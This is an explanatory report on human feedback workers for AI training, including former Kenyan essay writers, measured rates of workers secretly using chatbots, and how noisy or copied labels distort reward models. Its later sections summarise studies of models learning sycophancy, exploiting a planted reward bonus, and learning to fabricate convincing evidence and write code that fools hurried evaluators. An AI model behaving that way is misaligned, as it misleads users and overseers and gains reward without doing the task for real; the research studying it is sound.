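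Both studies suggest that people who cheat in one setting are more likely to cheat in another. If the essay trade attracted people who minded cheating less than their classmates did, some would presumably still mind it less after moving to AI work. But the effects in India were small. The nurses, who already had government jobs, also cheated less than the students, and only 9% reported such improbable totals. One would not expect this if the job mostly attracted cheats, although nurses and students differ in many other ways.

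This sorting is also likely to be weaker in Kenya, because people's choice of work tells us less about their character when they have few alternatives. Hanna and Wang's students were choosing careers at universities where both government and private jobs were realistic options. Many Kenyan essay writers had no comparable choice because they needed money while studying or could not find a graduate job. Most of those in Walker's survey had entered the work through a friend or relative.

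The fare-dodging study also found that passengers who had just been fined behaved more honestly in the laboratory than other fare dodgers, at least in tasks that did not mention transport. So even people with a record of cheating seem to respond to the risk of being caught. In the formula, a recent fine may have made q seem larger to them.

### Whom essay writers deceive

All this assumes, debatably, that essay writing is dishonest in a way that matters for feedback work. A student who hands in a bought essay deceives the university, but the writer has usually given the client what the client ordered. In feedback work the client is the AI developer, and a worker who secretly uses a chatbot deceives that client. A writer who had always dealt honestly with students would therefore not be repeating an old habit by cheating a developer.

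Before chatbots, essay mills were quite strict about plagiarism and could ban an account for it, because clients were paying for work written from scratch.

The writers also defend their work on moral grounds. Some of those Kingori interviewed in Nairobi objected to the word "fake" because their research and writing were real. George preferred to call himself an "intellectual surrogate". Sylvia said many people abroad owed their degrees, grants and promotions to Kenyan writers, and joked that those people were the writers' shadows. Kingori told KQED she was surprised by how much sympathy the writers had for students, whom they believed they were helping. Bundi regards the work as tutoring.

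This defence has some merit. The students start the deception and get the qualification, while the writer gets a few dollars a page and can't mention the experience on a CV. Chege, one of the writers in the documentary, postponed his own studies and paid for his sister to go to university. But the comparison with tutoring works only if the student learns from the essay. A tutor who writes a model answer doesn't expect the pupil to hand it in as their own work.

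Some of the writers do not accept the defence. Philippa, who has a master's degree in public health and often wrote nursing papers, told Kingori that it sometimes felt wrong, because the student would go on to treat real patients. "It's just wrong but we need the job," she said. A man using the name William told CBS News that he was ashamed of helping others cheat, although he made over $2,000 a month by buying accounts and passing the work to other writers. People who feel guilty about a job they need still have a conscience, or some m in the terms used earlier, but the money outweighs it.

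Some writers also take a more active part in the deception. Collins, the writer in Nanyuki, sometimes got direct access to a college's website, where he submitted tests, joined group discussions and talked to professors as if he were the student, according to downes.ca. William's arrangement and the false profile pictures on essay sites mislead the student, who may not know who is writing the essay. And a writer who hands over a chatbot's draft as original work cheats the client in the same way that worries AI developers.

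It therefore makes sense to distinguish between essay writers. A person who spent the 2010s researching and writing essays has practised real research and writing, even though the essays helped students cheat. Someone who ran a dozen accounts, or who entered the trade after 2022 and sold disguised chatbot text, has practised deceiving clients. A vendor that excluded everyone with "academic writing" on their profile would reject both kinds of writer and miss anyone who left it off.

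### Useful skills and a possible bad habit

Essay writers' skills are close to what vendors say they want. The writers have to understand an unfamiliar subject in a few hours, find sources and follow detailed instructions from someone they will never meet. Many learned quickly. The Independent reported that one writer, Ms Mbugua, had a month's training and was soon writing about whether humans should colonise space and whether euthanasia is wrong. She made $320 in her best month, more than she had ever earned before.

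Good writers also learned to adapt to the reader. Gizmodo's *Spare a Thought for the Kenyan Essay Writers* recounts how one writer in the documentary explained that a journalism student and a criminal law student would write different papers because they have different perspectives. This skill is useful for writing a chatbot's answer to a particular kind of user. Years of working to university marking schemes should also help someone write marking criteria for a model, or apply another person's criteria consistently.

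The same experience could also teach a writer that looking expert can be enough. An essay writer gets paid when the client is satisfied, and a good mark satisfies the client. The marker may have dozens of other essays to read, so a confident argument with tidy references can do well even if the writer has misunderstood a source. A person who has learned this may write model answers that look more expert than they are, or prefer such answers when comparing a chatbot's replies. Fluent answers already tend to mislead hurried evaluators, and this habit would make the problem worse.

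This worry is reasonable, but it doesn't apply equally to all essay writers. Atticus, from the documentary, specialised in mathematics and engineering, where a wrong answer usually loses marks however well it reads, whereas an essay about colonising space has no correct answer. A person who knows how to make weak work look strong may also be good at noticing weak chatbot answers that look strong. No published study has compared former essay writers with other feedback workers on this point.

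Successful students learn to please a marker just as essay writers do, and feedback work can teach this too. One GlobalLogic rater told The Guardian that when two raters disagreed, they had to meet to reach a consensus, and that "the more domineering of the two bullied the other" into changing the rating. Casilli, also quoted in the article, agreed that more confident or motivated people can sway such decisions. A worker who goes through this often enough may start giving the rating that colleagues will accept, whatever their previous job.

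### How much each explanation accounts for

As a rough calculation, suppose that 20% of ordinary feedback workers take shortcuts and that the rate among former essay writers is 7.1 percentage points higher, a generous reading of Hanna and Wang's figure for nurses. If former essay writers make up 2% of the workforce, as in the earlier example, they raise the overall rate from 20% to about 20.1%. If they make up 60% of the workers on a single project, the rate there would be about 24%, which a developer might well notice.

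The borrowed figure compares people who seemed to cheat at dice with people who didn't, so it may be far too high or too low for essay writers. But the writers' past would make much difference across the industry only if they were very numerous or far more dishonest than other workers, and there is no good evidence of either. Bad deadlines and insecure work, by contrast, can affect everyone on a project at once.

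The case for blaming pay and deadlines also has a weakness, because it rests mostly on workers' descriptions of their conditions and on a formula that assumes people weigh pros and cons. None of these sources measures whether more people use a chatbot when the same task has a shorter time limit. Even so, raters in the United States with no known connection to essay mills have described in some detail how managers pushed them to work faster than they could work well. That pressure is enough to explain a good deal of poor feedback, whatever the workers' past.

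A worker's past seems most likely to matter in how well they can conceal chatbot use. Two people with the same insecure contract may be equally tempted to use a chatbot, but one who has made a living disguising AI text will probably be harder to catch. This applies much more to writers who took up that work after 2022 than to those who left contract cheating earlier. It gives a vendor more reason to examine the work than to ask where the worker learned to write.

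## How much feedback work is handed to a chatbot?

Nobody outside the vendors knows how often feedback workers pass their tasks to a chatbot. The best measurements come from related kinds of online work, mainly research surveys and small writing jobs. They range from 1% of submissions to more than 80% of participants, largely because the platforms, the tasks and the definitions of "use" differ. The evidence from the AI industry consists of dismissals, leaked documents and confessions, which leave little doubt that the practice is common but don't establish a rate.

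### The first estimates

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made an early and influential estimate about six months after ChatGPT's release. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, $1 to summarize the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. They chose this task because it is laborious for a person and easy for a chatbot. They collected only 46 summaries from 44 workers.

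To tell which summaries a chatbot had written, the researchers tried GPTZero, a commercial detector, but it detected only six of the ten ChatGPT summaries they gave it. They therefore trained their own classifier to separate human from machine text. The human examples were the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries that workers had written for an earlier study, before ChatGPT existed. The machine examples were 320 summaries that ChatGPT had written from the instructions given to workers. The classifier correctly labelled about 99% of summaries it had not seen in training.

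The classifier gives each summary a probability of being machine-written. The researchers counted 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as machine-written with a threshold of 50%, and 15 (33%) with a threshold of 98%. The often-quoted range of 33 to 46% comes from these two thresholds. The real uncertainty is wider because the sample was so small. The 95% confidence interval runs from 31 to 61% for the looser count and from 20 to 45% for the stricter one.

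The task page logged what workers typed, copied and pasted, which provided a check on the classifier. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. For another 13, workers had pasted text that had little in common with the original abstract, so it probably came from somewhere else. The classifier labelled 10 of those as machine-written. Both results are reassuring, but five typed summaries are a weak test, because a classifier that mislabelled a third of human-written summaries would still label all five correctly about one time in eight.

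### What happened when researchers asked workers not to use AI

In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the summary-writing task on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research studies. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) reports the results. The researchers first collected summaries from 168 workers without mentioning AI, and estimated that about a third had used it. They then divided 720 workers among nine versions of the task. An estimated 27.6% used AI when there were no restrictions, compared with about 16% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use a chatbot and made the text harder to copy.

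The AI-assisted summaries kept 40% of the keywords carrying essential information, compared with 31% for the human ones, but they resembled one another much more closely. Among the summaries that the classifier labelled as human, those from workers directly asked to avoid AI kept fewer keywords than the rest. So a vendor that judged each answer separately might well prefer the work of workers who broke the rules by using AI.

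The experiment also gives a reason to distrust workers' reports of their own AI use. When the researchers made the direct request but left copying easy, the classifier's estimate fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%, while the share of workers who later admitted using ChatGPT fell from 15.8% to 3.0%. Each version had only about 80 participants, so 3% is two or three people. Still, the request seems to have discouraged admissions more than use. Across all nine versions, there was very strong evidence, such as an implausibly fast completion time, that 31 workers had used AI, and only 11 of them admitted it. Since vendors commonly ban AI in feedback work, a survey asking feedback workers about it would probably underestimate its use.

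### The same survey on two platforms

Those estimates are now more than three years old. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) gave a five-minute survey about drones and privacy to Americans with good records on Prolific or Mechanical Turk. They identified likely AI use from copying and pasting and from participants' own admissions. By this measure, 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (84%) had used AI.

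The Mechanical Turk figure may represent fewer than 41 people choosing to use a chatbot. About 41% of the participants there had closely related internet addresses, while nobody on Prolific did. A few people may have been running many accounts, as some do in the trade in Outlier accounts. A high rate of AI use can therefore partly reflect account sharing.

Xu and Malkin could not confirm which of their 150 Prolific participants had used a chatbot. None admitted to it, including the few whose behaviour suggested they had. The researchers gave the same survey to another 50 people on Prolific, asking them to avoid AI, and found no sign that any of them had used it. A direct request worked less well for Veselovsky and colleagues, but people have much less reason to use a chatbot for a short opinion survey than for a medical summary.

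Xu and Malkin's survey also included a multiple-choice question to check that participants had read a passage. Every chatbot they tried answered it correctly, but only 67% of the suspected AI users did, compared with 91% of everyone else. Xu and Malkin think that some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions carelessly. A feedback worker who has to choose between two replies and explain the choice could do the same. The reward model is trained on the choice, which would be a guess even if the explanation looked thoughtful.

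### Chat histories matched to submissions

The most direct measurement comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people in the United States, Britain and Canada who used ChatGPT at least weekly. They looked for messages that participants sent to ChatGPT while working on a study, and an AI model judged from each exchange whether ChatGPT had supplied any of the content the study required. The lead author checked 100 submissions by hand and agreed with the model on 88.

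The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 7,100 of them, or 1%, and the rate did not detectably rise over that period. The average worker had made about 1,750 submissions, and 68% of workers had used ChatGPT for at least one.

The 21 heaviest ChatGPT users, about 5% of the group, made 64% of the assisted submissions, or roughly 217 each. But the published figures imply that even they used it on only about one submission in 18.

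People handed over judgements as well as writing. About 53% of the assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer, and 55% involved something subjective, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation. A submission could fall into both groups. These are the closest equivalents in the data to rating a chatbot's replies. They were still rare, since 53% of the 1% of submissions that were assisted is about one submission in 190.

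Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, about the same share as for the rest. They paid in all 60 cases where they had made a payment decision and the chat showed that the study's instructions had banned AI.

AI use was somewhat surprisingly rare, given how low the risk of losing an account was. The simplest version of the formula for when a shortcut is worthwhile assumes that workers care only about money and that risk, so it would predict far more AI use. Some of the workers were presumably honest. Many studies also consist of quick questions, which a person can answer faster than they can paste them into a chatbot. In line with this, the odds of AI use were higher for longer tasks, and also for better-paid ones. Writing a model answer takes longer than answering a typical survey question, so the rate for that kind of feedback work is probably above 1%.

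Sehgal and colleagues may also have missed some use, because more than three-quarters of the 408 workers used other chatbots at least occasionally and the researchers did not have those histories. But people who use ChatGPT every week are probably more likely than others to use it for work, which would make the estimate too high for Prolific as a whole.

The same team surveyed a separate group of 2,500 Prolific workers. They asked some of them directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11% said yes. The others saw lists of statements and reported only how many were true, so nobody had to admit to using AI. Comparing the average counts for lists with and without the statement about AI gave an estimate that 14% had used it.

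Both figures look too low. In a follow-up, 63% of the people surveyed said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. Among the people who shared their histories, 68% had used it on a study. If the same share of the weekly users had done so, the true figure would be at least 43%. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the gap is large. Fear of punishment may not be the main reason, because hiding individual answers made little difference. Some people may have forgotten using ChatGPT once, two years earlier, or may not have thought of it as help.

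### Which figure fits feedback work?

Some feedback work, such as writing a model answer, is much like summarising an abstract, for which the 2023 estimates were around a third. Choosing between two short replies is more like answering a survey, for which the chat histories suggest about 1%. A sensible guess is that chatbots write a substantial share of some projects' model answers and decide a much smaller share of quick comparisons. But this extrapolates from people who were mostly taking part in research, whereas feedback workers may do the same kind of task for hours every day, and they know a good deal about chatbots.

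Researchers who hire people for similar work have seen AI use fairly often. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had paid online workers for written answers, 58 had used them to evaluate the output of AI models and 38 to collect training data. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed AI use at least once. This figure counts researchers, not the answers that came from a chatbot.

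The 44 relied mainly on an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each of which 28 mentioned. Neither sign is very reliable. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected AI users typically took longer than other participants, about ten minutes compared with six, although the difference could be due to chance. Nine of the 155 researchers, who had not been told to avoid AI, also said they had used it to fill in parts of the survey about AI use.

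### Dismissals from OpenAI projects

The strongest evidence from feedback work itself is in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media article. Cox obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than 10,000 contractors. One of them said that people used AI "all the time" and that it was "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". This person said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands.

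Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. "I'm not a bad person or worker," the contractor said. "I just needed a little boost." They found no joy in the job and didn't feel it contributed anything to society.

One of the documents bans reviewers from using AI, including the writing assistant Grammarly and AI translation. It also bans AI detectors because they "are not reliable". Reviewers have to judge the overall pattern of someone's work, and they must not tell the person what made them suspicious.

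Contractors also post examples in their Slack channels and ask whether AI wrote them. "Usually the answer is yes," one told Cox. People post an example only when it already looks suspicious, so these answers don't show how much of the work overall is written by AI.

Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, one of OpenAI's vendors. Mercor told Cox that its contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects" (LLMs are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT). It said it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. Mercor's statement supports the contractors' account of the rule and the penalty, but it doesn't establish how many people "tons" refers to. On a project of 5,000 people, it could mean 50 (1%) or 500 (10%).

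### Spam in a Scale AI project

The problem dates back at least to the first chatbot boom. In June 2025, Inc. magazine published an investigation by Sam Blum into Scale AI's work on Google's Gemini models. Techmeme's *Internal docs* summarises it as a flood of "spammy behavior" from unqualified contractors. The project, "Bulba Experts", was supposed to employ experts in various fields. Its internal documents, from 2023 and early 2024, called for excluding Kenyans and several other nationalities.

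According to Landymore's account of the investigation, the documents defined spam as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". A former Remotasks manager recalled that Scale once "dumped 800 spammers" into their team, and former contractors said many people got paid for nonsense. There was so much AI-generated text that Scale advised supervisors to run submissions through a detector, ZeroGPT. Reviewers on OpenAI's projects are now instructed not to do this.

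Scale spokesperson Joe Osborne said in a statement quoted by ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) that the company removed spam before delivery. That answers the charge that Google received bad data, but it doesn't contradict the claim that contractors submitted a lot of it, and a safeguard that relied on a detector may have missed some.

We can't work out a rate of chatbot use from the Bulba documents. Someone who types gibberish isn't using a chatbot, and a person without the right degree may have made honest mistakes. The figure of 800 is also one person's recollection, and we have no total to compare it with.

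### Workers who admit it

New Scientist found feedback workers willing to describe their own use of AI. *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026), an Albanian article about the investigation, says that many of the people paid to train advanced models use AI themselves, which is too vague to show how common the practice is.

A forum post by Infrapink quotes the magazine's interviews with two workers, identified as Alice and Bob. Alice felt "not in the slightest" guilty about using ChatGPT for training tasks and said that "only the sloppiest of users" get caught. She may be right, but the fact that she hasn't been caught doesn't show how many careful users have lost their accounts.

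Bob's account is more informative because he used AI against the rules while working for Outlier and was then promoted to a role in which he had to catch others doing it. He looked for chatbots in screenshots that monitoring software took at random intervals. He said that management "vacillated between light tolerance to outright banning". If so, the number of dismissals at Outlier would have risen and fallen with managers' attitude, even if workers' use of AI stayed the same.

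His promotion also fits the finding that AI-assisted work can score well. If a company promotes people on the apparent quality of their work, some may become reviewers by using AI. But this is only one case, and Bob may also have been good at the job.

### Deliberately bad ratings

Contractors can also give dishonest feedback without using a chatbot. A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose between responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They had felt guilty about doing this kind of work at first, and sometimes wanted to sabotage the models. They weren't sure that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

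Bad pay and tight deadlines could explain random choices, which save time. Deliberately picking the worst response takes longer because the worker has to read and judge the responses first. Better pay might not stop a worker who does this because they object to the technology.

A ban on AI wouldn't catch this person either, because no chatbot is involved. Random ratings are also hard to recognise from a few examples. Honest raters often disagree, and someone choosing at random between two answers will agree with any one of them about half the time. There is no good estimate of how many feedback workers rate at random, and one anonymous interview can show only that it happens.

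### What the number of dismissals can show

Even if Mercor published the number of people it had removed for using AI, we would need to know how good its reviewers were at spotting it. Suppose that they accuse a share c of all workers. Some of the accused really used AI, and some did not. The true share of users, p, is then

p = (c − f) / (d − f)

where

- d is the chance that reviewers accuse someone who used AI
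- f is the chance that they accuse someone who didn't.

If a vendor dismisses 3% of its workers for using AI and never accuses anyone wrongly, the share who used AI depends on how many of them its reviewers catch. It is 6% if they catch half and 30% if they catch one in ten. If the reviewers wrongly accuse 1% of honest workers, those estimates fall to about 4% and 22%. If they wrongly accuse 3%, the dismissals are consistent with nobody using AI.

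In the second study by Veselovsky and colleagues, there was very strong evidence of chatbot use for 31 of the 720 workers, or about 4%, while the classifier's estimates averaged about 22% across the nine versions of the task. If the classifier was right, a reviewer who acted only on very strong evidence would have caught about one user in five. A less cautious reviewer would catch more users but also accuse more honest workers. TechRepublic describes a Scale list of contractors who were "mistakenly banned", which suggests that such errors do happen.

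A rise in dismissals is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that more people are using AI, that reviewers have got better at noticing it, or that managers have stopped tolerating it.

### What former essay writers might add

There is no sign that any of this depends on essay writers. The participants in the two most recent measurements lived in the United States, Britain and Canada. The contractors dismissed from OpenAI's projects have no known connection to Kenya or to contract cheating. Scale's memos singled out Kenya and other countries, but a ban on whole countries doesn't show who in them was using chatbots.

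Former essay writers who were paid to humanize AI text could still make AI use in feedback work harder to count. If they used that skill there, reviewers would catch fewer of them, and detected cases would understate actual use. This is an inference, as no known source documents a former essay writer disguising AI text in a feedback job.

The size of the effect would depend on how many former essay humanizers worked on the same project. Suppose a project has 1,000 workers and 20% of them use AI, with the same rate among former humanizers as among everyone else. Reviewers catch half of the ordinary users but only one in ten of the former humanizers who use AI. If 20 of the workers are former humanizers, reviewers will catch about 98 people. A vendor that knew its reviewers normally caught half would estimate that 19.7% of the workers used AI. If 600 of the workers are former humanizers, reviewers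 will catch only 52 people, and the vendor's estimate will be 10.4%, about half the true figure.

In that second project, former humanizers would make up 60% of the people using AI but only 23% of those caught. So the apparent absence of essay writers among dismissed contractors is weak evidence that essay writers aren't using AI.

Two things limit this effect. Disguising text takes time, and students pay extra for it, while a feedback worker on a fixed fee or a short deadline earns nothing extra. The skill also matters only when there is writing to disguise, such as a model answer, a list of marking criteria or an explanation of a rating. When the task is just to pick the better of two replies, the choice looks the same whether a person or a chatbot made it, so a worker with no experience of humanizing can hide AI use just as easily.

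## What does careless or AI-written feedback do to a model?

Careless feedback mostly makes training less efficient, while feedback copied from a chatbot can teach a model to prefer worse answers. Careless errors go in both directions and largely cancel out, but a chatbot tends to repeat the same mistakes, so they add up across everyone who copies it. The harm also depends on whether the workers were comparing answers, writing them or setting marking criteria.

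Researchers call errors in feedback labels "label noise". The noise is random if the errors cancel out and systematic if they lean one way.

### How choices become scores

Most reward models turn workers' choices into scores with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two answers, a and b, it is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b)

where

- r_a and r_b are the scores of the two answers
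- σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any difference in scores into a probability.

If the scores are equal, people are equally likely to choose either answer. If a scores 0.20 higher than b, people choose it 55% of the time, and if it scores 1.39 higher, they choose it 80% of the time. Training fits the scores to the recorded choices, so if 80% of workers pick a, its score ends up about 1.39 higher than b's. Errors in the recorded choices therefore change the scores.

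### Random errors

Take a group of workers who record the wrong choice with probability ε, whatever the question. If a share p of people really prefer answer a, the share of labels in its favour will be

p′ = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε

which rearranges to

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

If each preference label is flipped at random with probability ε, the preferred answer's expected share of the labels moves closer to one half. Its margin over one half is multiplied by (1 − 2ε), so it stays ahead as long as ε is below one half.

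If 20% of raters guess, about half of their guesses will be wrong, so about 10% of all labels will be wrong (ε = 0.1). A true preference of 80% then appears as 74%, and the gap in scores falls from 1.39 to 1.05.

The developer can restore the lost precision by buying more labels. A close comparison needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many, or about 1.56 times. An 80% preference needs about 1.9 times as many, because a 74–26 split also varies more from sample to sample than an 80–20 one. The multiple rises steeply with the noise, reaching at least 25 if 80% of raters guess.

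A worker who always clicks the left-hand answer does about as much damage as one who chooses at random, provided the platform shuffles the sides. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a more general version of this, in which errors that favour one side are equivalent to errors in both directions. But if the platform always put a new model's answers on the left, that worker's choices would favour the new model.

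### Experiments with random errors

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) of Google measured the effect of noise. They trained a large reward model and treated its verdicts as correct. A smaller language model wrote eight answers to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. They then corrupted a chosen share of the reward model's verdicts on these pairs and trained the smaller model on the result. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a conversation.

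The researchers measured the trained model's win rate, which is how often its answer beat one from the same model before this training. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the share of wrong labels by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but it made the model worse at 50%, when the labels contained no information.

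The formula for random errors suggests why the decline gets steeper. Matching the precision of clean labels takes about 6 times as many labels at 30% noise, 25 times as many at 40% and 100 times as many at 45%, but the researchers kept the number of labels fixed as the noise increased.

More recent work also finds that models tolerate a good deal of random noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on clean labels scored 84.3% on RewardBench, a standard test. The score fell to 80.4% when researchers replaced a quarter of the training labels with random ones, 75.7% when they replaced half, and 53.2%, close to chance, when they replaced all of them. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and performance still followed much the same trend as with clean labels. The paper's theory predicts that noisy labels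 need more comparisons before the trend appears.

Gao and colleagues also tried three types of noise and found that the type made little difference. One gave every label the same chance of being flipped, another mostly flipped labels on close calls, and the third added a random error to each answer's score. A chatbot might consistently favour a particular kind of answer, which none of these types of noise did, so the finding doesn't extend to workers who copy a chatbot's choices.

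### Errors that lean one way

Imagine a type of question on which a popular chatbot picks the better answer only 10% of the time, perhaps because the better answer is short and the chatbot favours long ones. If a share s of the labels comes from this chatbot, the better answer receives

p′ = (1 − s)p + 0.1s

of the labels. It loses its majority once s passes (p − 0.5)/(p − 0.1). A human preference of 80% reverses when about 43% of the labels are copies, but a preference of 55% reverses at about 11%.

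Judging by chatbot use in similar work, few projects are likely to reach 43%. But 11% seems possible on some, especially where each comparison takes a long time. The danger is therefore greatest for close preferences, which probably include many of the choices that give a chatbot its character, such as how blunt or cautious to be.

More data doesn't help. With 20% of the labels copied, a 55% preference for the better answer falls to 46%. The worse answer would then win a majority in about 79% of samples of 101 labels. With samples of 10,001 labels, which would cost the developer about a hundred times as much, it would win almost every time.

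Spot checks might not reveal the problem either. If these questions make up 5% of a project and the chatbot is right on 95% of the others, a worker who copied all its answers would be right about 91% of the time and would look like a good worker.

### Training methods that allow for noise

Researchers have developed training methods that correct for errors in the labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Training minimises a penalty, or loss, that is high when the model favours the answer the worker rejected. If each label has a known chance ε of being wrong, the corrected loss is

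L_corrected = [(1 − ε)L(label as recorded) − εL(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε).

On average, this equals the loss that the correct labels would have given. According to the book, ε is between 5% and 20% in most real annotation.

The correction works only for random errors, because it widens the recorded margin without changing which answer is ahead. In the example with 20% of labels copied, the better answer had 46% of the labels. A developer who assumed a 10% rate of random errors would adjust that to 45%, making the error slightly larger.

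Real noise also varies from question to question. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, and argues that reward models tend to memorise the resulting errors. Some newer methods don't need to know the pattern of errors in advance. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested one on random flips and on flips that depended on the answers' length, and found that it beat earlier noise-resistant methods on both. This is encouraging because a chatbot could plausibly favour longer answers. But length is easy to measure, and a chatbot may have other preferences that nobody has thought to test.

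### How training enlarges a small lean

A slight bias in the labels can become a strong bias in the finished model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how this happens when raters favour answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. In the idealised version of RLHF they analyse, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here r is the answer's score, and β measures how strongly training favours high scores.

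Suppose a model agrees with a certain mistake half the time and corrects it the other half, and that 54% of the labels favour agreement. The agreeing answer's score is then higher by 0.16. Training raises the rate of agreement from 50% to 54% if β is 1, and to 83% if β is 10. With β at 10, a model that initially agreed only 1% of the time would reach about 5%, because there was little agreement to amplify.

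This would happen even with unlimited data. The direction depends on an average over comparisons between answers that agree and answers that correct, weighted by the strength of each preference. A few comparisons in which nearly everyone prefers the correction can therefore outweigh many in which a slight majority prefers agreement.

The researchers tested how common such a bias is in practice, using questions in which the user expressed a mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers also had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the theory predicts, choosing from more answers increased agreement on the prompts where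 agreeing answers had scored higher and reduced it on the others.

This can happen even when workers are honest. People may sincerely prefer an answer that sounds supportive, or may share the user's mistake. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that changes in a rater's state can also bias a reward model, which would be a concern if many raters work in the middle of the night. Copied labels therefore add to the biases already in sincere human feedback, though they may sometimes offset them.

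Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of a systematic error more directly by planting one. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, using an AI judge that marked its answers against a list of criteria. The planted error was a bonus for any answer with one irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. In six of eight setups, the model learned to exploit the bonus. The total score kept climbing while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell.

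The damage could be considerable. On a test of medical answers, the model scored 42.8 before training. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered its score to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. However, the bonus was 0.5, and a score above 0.5 without the bonus counted as completing the task. Few real biases are likely to be that large. In the two setups where the model didn't learn to exploit the bonus, it may have shown the rewarded feature too rarely at the start for training to reinforce it.

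### Hurried evaluators and convincing mistakes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on time-limited evaluators, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write computer programs. For the stories, they tried two reward models. One was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers, and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had typically checked a program with only two or three simple tests of their own.

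The researchers then hired people to judge work the models had produced before and after training. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to check each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program. The researchers paid $3 for a correct judgement about a story and $1.50 for an incorrect one, so the freelancers had a reason not to guess.

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their work more often. With the two reward models for stories, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% and from 47% to 70%. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained models, using the full three minutes on the stories and spending slightly longer on the programs. But the trained models had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to write tangled programs that passed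 the evaluators' own tests.

The experiment suggests that rushed raters are bad at spotting a model that has learned to sound right, so their labels would probably reward it for that. It doesn't measure what rushed labels do to a model, because the time limits applied to the people who judged the finished models, not to those whose choices had trained them.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the effect came from faults in the setup. The code cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models had no access to the stories, so they could reward an argument only for how convincing it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49%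 to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment.

This is a serious objection, although the critics repeated only one of the three experiments and didn't hire people to judge the results. The fault also makes the experiment more relevant to feedback work, because a rater with no time to read a 5,000-word document is in much the same position as a reward model that isn't given it. But when the critics gave the newer model the shortened stories again, its accuracy stayed close to chance and didn't fall. Missing information can stop a model from learning the truth, but it's less clear how often it also teaches the model to mislead people.

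### When the copied work is a written answer

Copying does more harm in written answers than in comparisons because developers train models to imitate the answers. A model will imitate bad examples even if they are a minority, whereas the majority outvotes a minority of bad votes in a comparison.

For instance, suppose 1,000 model answers all mention the same fact. Workers write 700 of them, getting the fact right in 560 and wrong in various ways in the other 140. A chatbot writes the remaining 300 and makes the same mistake in all of them. A model that imitates this mixture faithfully will repeat the chatbot's mistake about 30% of the time. Later training on comparisons could reduce that, but only if the raters notice the mistake.

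Copying also makes the examples more alike, as it did with the summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues collected. Using several chatbots may not restore the variety. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites research that found an "artificial hivemind", meaning that models from different companies give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. A developer who pays a hundred people to write the opening of a story could get only a few distinct ideas, even if the writers copy from different chatbots.

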